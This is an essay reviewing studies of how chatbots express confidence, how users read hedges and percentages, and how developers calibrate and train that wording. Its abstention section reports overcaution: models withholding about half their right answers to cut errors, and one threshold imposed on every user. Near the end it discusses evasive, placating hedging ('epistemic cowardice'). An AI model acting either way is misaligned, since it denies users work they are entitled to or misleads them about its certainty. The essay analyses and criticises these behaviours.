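Chatbots rarely show a probability next to an answer, so most users have to judge from the prose how likely it is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information is lost this way by comparing a model's confidence, calculated from token probabilities, with people's confidence in the same answers after they read the model's explanations.

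### What readers infer from an explanation

In the study, 301 participants in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The model's confidence was the probability of the chosen letter for multiple choice and P(True) for trivia.

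The table compares the model's confidence with readers' estimates, first for the model's ordinary explanations and then for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

| | ECE: model | ECE: readers, ordinary wording | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUROC: model | AUROC: readers, ordinary wording | AUROC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
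| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Readers given the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated the two fairly well. Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better than the others.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions exaggerates this. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence evenly over its range, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions used. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident by 22 points without misreading any explanation. The selection doesn't explain all of the overconfidence, because PaLM2's readers had the largest calibration error even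 though the selection hardly changed its accuracy (51% before and 50% after).

### The effect of length and wording

For 179 of the 301 participants, the researchers varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones 24 to 34, and replies without an explanation about nine.

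Readers were more confident in an answer when its wording was more certain and when its explanation was longer. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). The models could also write at length in support of wrong answers, so a detailed explanation from them may be less reason for trust than one from a person.

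The wording sometimes changed the argument as well. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, so they have the same velocity afterwards. GPT-3.5 had chosen that answer, but when the prompt told it to explain briefly why it wasn't sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ and that another option was correct. Some of the drop in readers' confidence may come from bad arguments against the answer. The replies without an explanation don't have this problem.

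Steyvers and colleagues simulated a chatbot whose wording always matched its confidence by keeping only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to fit. No participant actually used such a chatbot. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%. They chose these cut-offs to give the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, ECE was 0.203 and AUROC 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remained.

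Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only someone who has another way to find the right one. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Outside an experiment, people can look the answer up or ask an expert.

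### What people think "85% confident" means

People disagree about what a chatbot's confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for displaying confidence, including percentages. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

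Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and is marked 85%. Someone who reads this as the probability that the whole answer is correct will think there is a 15% chance that it is wrong. Someone who reads it as the share of claims that are true will expect about three false ones and may look for them. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer may not look for errors at all. Eight interviews can show that people read the number in these different ways, but not how common each reading is.

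Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot isn't confident, compared with 42% for role-playing, entertainment and games. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

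### How a confidence label changes first impressions

In the experiment that followed, 5,151 American adults each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot exchange for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some screenshots showed a right answer and others a wrong one. Some people saw no indicator of reliability. Others saw source icons, a high or low confidence label in one of two designs, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

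People rated the accuracy of answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77, and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the confidence label affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. Replacing the labels with percentages, such as 85% and 30%, made no detectable difference. If people had treated these as probabilities, we would expect a much larger gap.

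Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot slightly more with plain labels or source icons than with percentages. This comparison is weak evidence of whether a display is useful, because it averages over high and low confidence. If people took a display seriously, it would raise their trust when confidence was high and lower it when confidence was low, and the two effects could cancel out.

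The experiment also can't show whether calibrated confidence would help people. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. They measured impressions rather than decisions, and each person saw only one answer, so nobody could learn from experience how reliable the indicator was.

After the researchers told people whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one. This makes sense, because a confidence figure adds no evidence about whether an answer is right once the reader knows. It should still affect trust in the chatbot's next answer, since a chatbot that assigns 30% confidence to its wrong answers is more useful than one that assigns them 85%.

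Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 points among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues think people judge confident errors especially harshly, and suggest that cautious indicators may be safer. Part of the difference may arise because ratings that start higher have further to fall.

### Medical questions

People rated the medical answer as less accurate (3.60) than the gardening answer (3.73) or the mathematical one (3.75), and they trusted it less both before and after learning whether it was right. These results suggest that people were warier of the medical answer whatever the confidence indicator. Warren and colleagues add that the indicators seemed to work less well for the medical question, but their statistical tests don't support this, since they showed no significant interaction between the topic and the level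 of confidence.

Even this result rests on a single medical question. Every version of the answer ended by advising the user to consult a healthcare professional, which may have lowered the ratings. The wrong answer recommended a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg, but correctness had no detectably larger effect on ratings for this question than for the others, so people's extra wariness doesn't show that they could spot the error.

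### When the advice is wrong by design

Readers who can't judge an answer can still decline to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do so when the advice is almost always wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always answer "I don't know". Some also had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it usually got these questions wrong.

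Without AI and with no money at stake, people declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. With AI, they declined between 1% and 6% of the time. This drop was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments without money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Half of its participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

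| | "I don't know" | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17.3% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| AI, no money at stake | 1.4% | 10.0% | 75.9% |
| No AI, money at stake | 21.1% | 33.4% | 37.7% |
| AI, money at stake | 1.8% | 17.3% | 73.5% |

Average confidence was within about 4 points of the share of correct answers without AI, but 56 to 66 points too high with it. When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but their confidence still nearly doubled when AI was available. Under the payment rule, the average person lost about 38 cents over the six questions with AI and 7 cents without it, while someone who always answered "I don't know" would have lost nothing.

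Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people willing to respond with less certainty. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people with AI were too confident. When gains and losses are equal, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering was the right choice given what they believed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare people who are equally confident. If those with AI answered more often at 40% confidence than those without it, the advice would have lowered the threshold.

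Because the advice was deliberately wrong, a drop in "I don't know" meant that people were accepting errors, and some gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. If the advice had usually been right, the drop might have meant that people had learned the answers. Many seem to have copied the advice. In four of the experiments, the AI answers came from a fixed set of 18, three for each question. One of them, that a cartoon turtle is green, is correct according to the paper's answer key, and another, that the team wears white with blue trim, is partly right. Someone who copied every answer would therefore average about 6% to 11% correct. In the last experiment, people with AI and no money at stake got 7% correct.

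The design can't show that people were unreasonable to trust the advice. They didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, so they were much like a student misled by a misprint in a reliable reference book. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to those models would have had good reason to trust an AI answer about a film.

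The experiments also don't show whether AI makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use, or whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when advice is mostly right. They don't test stated confidence either, because the advice came without a probability. Such a test would mix right and wrong advice, attach a calibrated probability to each answer, and measure whether people decline to answer more often when the probability is low.

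### What "likely" and "possible" mean

Models often express confidence in words, and people differ widely in how they interpret those words. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. The average reading of "common" ranged from 34% to 71% between studies, and that of "rare" from 7% to 21%. On European drug labels, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%, but the pooled average of the public's readings was 10%, a hundred times the top of that range.

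Individual interpretations differ even more than the averages do. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, readers of Scottish avalanche forecasts took "likely" to mean anything from under 10% to 100%. Of 19 professional forecasters, 10 put it at 50% or less. Context may explain some of this, since a 10% chance is high for setting off an avalanche.

People don't always agree on which of two phrases conveys a higher probability. Kucharski's *CAPphrase* collected interpretations of 19 probability phrases from over 5,000 people. He reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that respondents split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" means something is more likely. More than half of the percentages people gave were multiples of 10, so readers may also attach little importance to the difference between 87% and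 90%.

Suppose a model writes "likely" only for answers with a 70% chance of being right, and three readers take the word to mean 50%, 70% and 90%. The model's use of the word is perfectly calibrated, but only the second reader ends up with the right probability. If the readers act only on answers above 60%, the first will wrongly ignore these answers, and if they act only above 80%, the third will wrongly follow them.

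In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with human figures from Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz's 1990 review of 20 studies.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions higher numbers than people did. For "likely" and "unlikely", the models' averages were about 5 points higher per word (the two add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people). So if a model describes a side effect as "unlikely", a typical reader may assume a slightly lower risk than the number the model gives that word. Petridis and colleagues found only weak evidence that the difference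 is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. But the human average is misleading because people fall into two groups, one reading the word as close to 0 and the other as close to 50. If everyone said either 0 or 50, an average of 37 would mean that about three quarters had said 50. The models would then disagree only with the minority who take "possible" to mean "barely possible".

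The size of the difference also depends on the choice of human studies. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools several studies and gives "possible" an average of 46, which would reduce the difference from about 14 points to 5. The 1990 figures may be out of date, and both comparisons ignore context.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Llama3-8B was off by 27.7 points, worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50. For the best models, little is lost when the same model turns a number into a word and back. Much more can be lost when a person reads the word, because readers may take a word like "likely" to mean different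 probabilities.

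## How confidence should be communicated to users

The best format for communicating confidence depends on what readers will use it for, which is often deciding whether to act on an answer or check it first. Words can be ambiguous, since one reader may take "likely" to mean 50%, another 70% and a third 90%. Giving a number avoids this ambiguity, but numbers can mislead people too.

### When 80% is enough

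Suppose that acting on an answer brings a benefit if the answer is right and has a cost if it is wrong, both compared with not acting on it. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected gain is

p × benefit − (1 − p) × cost

which is positive when

p > cost / (cost + benefit)

Suppose a chatbot suggests a spreadsheet formula. Trying it saves ten minutes if it works and wastes two if it doesn't, so it is worth trying if its probability of working is above 2/12, or about 17%. Another user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with a blood-pressure drug, and the chatbot answers yes. Relying on that answer instead of calling a pharmacist saves five minutes if the answer is right. If it is wrong, the user is ill for a day, which we can count as 500 minutes. The threshold is then 500/505, or about 99%.

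If both answers have an 80% chance of being right, trying the formula gains 7.6 minutes on average, while skipping the call loses 96. The first user should act and the second should check. (The penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers on tests use the same arithmetic.)

A chatbot usually doesn't know how serious a mistake would be for a particular user, so a label such as "high confidence" can't be right for everyone. Users can apply their own thresholds only if the chatbot gives them a calibrated probability.

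### A number and its label

Confidence given as a number is the easiest to compare with a threshold, and developers can check the number against past results and correct it. The main objection is that a bare "90%" may suggest more than anyone has measured. Users disagree about what the figure refers to, and they can't tell whether it comes from a tested record or is just something the model wrote.

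Much of this is the fault of the missing label. Imagine a parent who asks for a child's dose of a medicine and gets an answer marked 90%. With invented test results, an honest label might read:

> There is a 90% chance that the dose in the first sentence is right. This figure doesn't cover the rest of the answer. The model's original figure was 97%, and a program lowered it to match past results. We tested the program on 4,000 questions about adult doses, in English. It gave 90% to 1,000 answers, of which 903 were right. We can't tell you whether this dose is one of the wrong ones.

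The parent can see from this that the tests covered only adults, so the record may not hold for a child. The label also includes the source of the figure, which matters because different methods can give very different figures. Few people would read all this under every reply, so a chatbot could show the first two sentences and let users click to see the rest.

### Answers with many claims

If an answer makes ten claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each claim would need a probability of about 99%.

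Errors in one answer often aren't independent. A model that has confused two people with the same name may get all ten claims in an answer wrong. If each claim has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true could be as high as 90% when errors occur together. A developer who wants to give one confidence figure for a long answer therefore has to test that figure on whole answers.

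Marking confidence claim by claim is often more useful than giving one figure for the whole answer. For example, one answer might have ten claims at 90% each, and another nine claims at 99% and one at 40%. If the errors are independent, both have about the same chance of being entirely true, 35% and 37%. But a reader who checks the 40% claim, and corrects it if necessary, raises the second answer's chance to 91%. Checking one claim in the first answer raises its chance only to 39%.

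Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, recommend attaching warnings to specific details, such as a single date or line of code. They also use this recommendation to answer the objection that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. A percentage after every sentence would be tiresome too, so for running text the realistic choice is between different ways of expressing confidence in words.

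### Words from a fixed scale

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have already tried giving words fixed meanings. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the report, then asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. American agencies now have a standard list of terms, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC):

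| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The best case for a verbal scale is that words are easy to read and a broad category doesn't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Writers seem able to use one well. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated, though somewhat too cautious.

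The main objection to a fixed scale of probability words is that readers don't adopt the official meanings. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the IPCC's reports, and people interpreted the probability words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the word brought their interpretations closer to the definitions, so a chatbot with a fixed scale should probably write "very likely (80–95%)" every time. However, someone who will act only if the probability is at least 90% still can't tell from that range whether to act.

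The two scales also conflict. An event with a probability of 60% is "likely" to an American intelligence analyst but not to the IPCC. A language model learns from both kinds of report, and from many writers who follow no scale, so a developer who wants fixed meanings for such words has to train the model to use them.

Phrases that express confidence, such as "likely", need to be corrected against results. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) describes a way to do this without replacing the phrases with numbers. It treats each phrase as a distribution of probabilities rather than a single value, and works out which phrase a speaker should use instead of their usual one. For example, if the findings a radiologist calls "likely" nearly always turn out to be present, the radiologist should start writing "very likely".

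### Hedging within the prose

Without a fixed scale, a model can still write "I think" or "this may be out of date" where that seems appropriate. Such wording can give the reason for the doubt as well as its degree. Yona and colleagues contrast "It depends on what you meant by X" with "I do not recall X". The first calls for a clearer question and the second for a search, but a figure of 60% wouldn't distinguish them.

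One objection to expressing confidence in words is that nobody knows how much doubt a given phrase conveys. Among the phrases GPT-4o used on a set of science questions, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* lists average probabilities of 0.65 for "I'm confident", 0.68 for "almost certain", 0.71 for "I think" and 1.00 for "pretty sure".

Before trying to fix this, one has to decide what the wording should match. Wording is calibrated if it matches how often such answers are right. It is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, which researchers usually measure by asking the question again several times and counting how many of the new replies contradict the first. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores a reply like this:

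faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how sure a claim sounds, from 0 to 1, and confidence is the share of the model's other replies that don't contradict it. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two across a reply's claims. For example, the reply "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes two claims. Suppose the first sounds completely certain (1.0) and no other reply contradicts it, while the second sounds half certain (0.5) and 10% of the other replies contradict it. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. "Possibly" expresses too much doubt here, because the model would nearly always give that year again.

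Faithfulness and calibration can require different wording. A model that repeats a popular misconception in every reply is faithful if it states the misconception without hedging. If only 70% of its unanimous answers to such questions are right, calibrated wording would be closer to "probably". For base models that reason about mathematics, whose sampled agreement is lower than their accuracy, faithful wording would express too much doubt.

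Yona and colleagues prefer faithfulness partly because it is easier to achieve. The model needs access only to its own uncertainty, not to the truth, and researchers can check a single answer without an answer key. They accept that the model would still make confident errors, which they call "honest mistakes".

I would put less weight on faithfulness than they do when the stakes are high.

 

Someone who asks a model about a painkiller needs to know how often such answers are right. Wording that faithfully reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer helps them only to the extent that this consistency tracks accuracy. A developer can calibrate the wording by measuring how consistency relates to accuracy on questions with known answers, and choosing words that match the measured accuracy.

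### Training a model to hedge faithfully

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to hedge in this way. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured how much each answer agreed with the others. A second model then rewrote each answer to include a hedge based on that agreement, such as "possible" for 40–55%, "likely" for 55–70% and "certain" for above 90%. Training on the rewritten answers took about two and a half hours per model, and the method did not use the correct answers.

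This version of the faithfulness score is 1 when wording matches confidence perfectly and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.55–0.59, while the training raised it to 0.71–0.79. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

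Any such score depends on how researchers turn words into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three ways to do this: using values from human ratings, learning a conversion from a small set of examples, or having another model interpret the phrase in context. Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 judge how decisive the answers sounded, and took the meanings of the hedges from the scale they had used in training. This gives the trained models an advantage they might not have with ordinary readers.

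The scale's wording is also awkward at both ends. "Certain" applies even when one reply in eleven contradicts the answer, so it is far too strong for the painkiller question. At the low end, a trained model that was asked who directed the film *Two of Us* replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. That may accurately report a weak guess, but "I don't know, though my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would be clearer.

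### The same hedge in different subjects

A model's hedges could still be useful if they had unusual meanings, as long as those meanings stayed the same, because a regular user would learn them. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether hedges have such stable meanings, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They averaged a model's sampled agreement over all the sentences containing a given phrase, then used that average to predict the agreement for new sentences with the same phrase.

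For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 0.11 on average for new questions from the same set and by 0.26 for questions from other sets. The predictions for all 13 models were less accurate across sets. The same phrase also tended to go with higher agreement on sets where the model was more accurate, so "I think" may express less doubt about an easy subject than about a hard one. A user who has learned how much doubt "probably" expresses in a model's answers about history could therefore misread it in answers about medicine.

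Gemini 3.1 Pro is an apparent exception, with errors of only 0.08 and 0.12. The meaning of its phrases was stable largely because they conveyed little, as average agreement hardly differed from one phrase to another.

The order of the phrases seemed more consistent. In 11 of the 13 models, the rankings from different sets had an average correlation of at least 0.68. However, Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For models like these, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but not much from which hedge it is.

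### Declining to answer

A model that answers "I don't know" can't mislead anyone about the question. That makes it the safest answer when a mistake would be serious and the user couldn't spot it, especially since people rarely say "I don't know" themselves after seeing an AI's answer.

A model that withholds answers to reduce its errors also withholds some right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.71, which is within the usual range for factual questions. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 right answers per 100 questions. The share withheld was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

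Declining to answer also imposes the same confidence threshold on every user. Someone asking for a spreadsheet formula would want one with a 30% chance of working, while someone asking about a painkiller shouldn't rely on an answer with a 95% chance of being right. Yona and colleagues would prefer that the model give the doubtful answer with a hedge. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treating a hedged error as a hypothesis. A hedged error is still wrong, so the proposal works only if readers notice the hedge and can check the claim.

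### Pointing to sources

A link to a source lets users check a claim themselves, even if the model is badly calibrated. For the painkiller question, the drug's official leaflet is more useful than any percentage the chatbot could give.

But a link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the claim, and it can reassure people who never open it. Many answers, such as forecasts or conclusions the model drew from several documents, also have no page to link to.

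A system that gives users sources still needs its own confidence estimates. Yona and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool has to judge when to search and how much to trust a page that conflicts with what it learned in training. The threshold formula also applies to the decision to search, so a two-second search is worthwhile even when the model is fairly confident if a mistake would be serious.

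### What developers ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 description of how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a model should decline to answer depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before, which the ranking doesn't specify. If a hedged right answer is worth 1, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong answer −1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a hedged wrong answer is worth −0.25 instead, the model should answer when that chance is above 20%.

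OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes such as incorrect medication dosages. In October 2026 the company reorganized the document around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also dropped much of the detailed style guidance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

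Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, is more specific about calibration. It says Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also acknowledge when it doesn't know something and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

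That passage combines both standards. Uncertainty that fits the evidence should lead to calibrated wording, and wording is faithful when it conveys the confidence the model has. The two standards agree if the model's own confidence is calibrated. If the evidence supports an answer with 60% confidence and the model would give that answer 95% of the time, no wording can satisfy both, and training has to change the model's confidence.

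Askell and Carlsmith also rule out deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, which they call "epistemic cowardice". One reply can't show whether a hedge is honest or evasive, but researchers could test for evasion by comparing how much a model hedges on controversial and uncontroversial questions where its sampled answers agree equally often. More hedging on the controversial ones would suggest evasion. Withholding a probability is sometimes acceptable, though, as in their example of a patient who wants to talk about a diagnosis without hearing how likely a treatment is to work.

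Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Developers now rarely publish calibration results, so users have little way to tell how far the models' calibration falls short.
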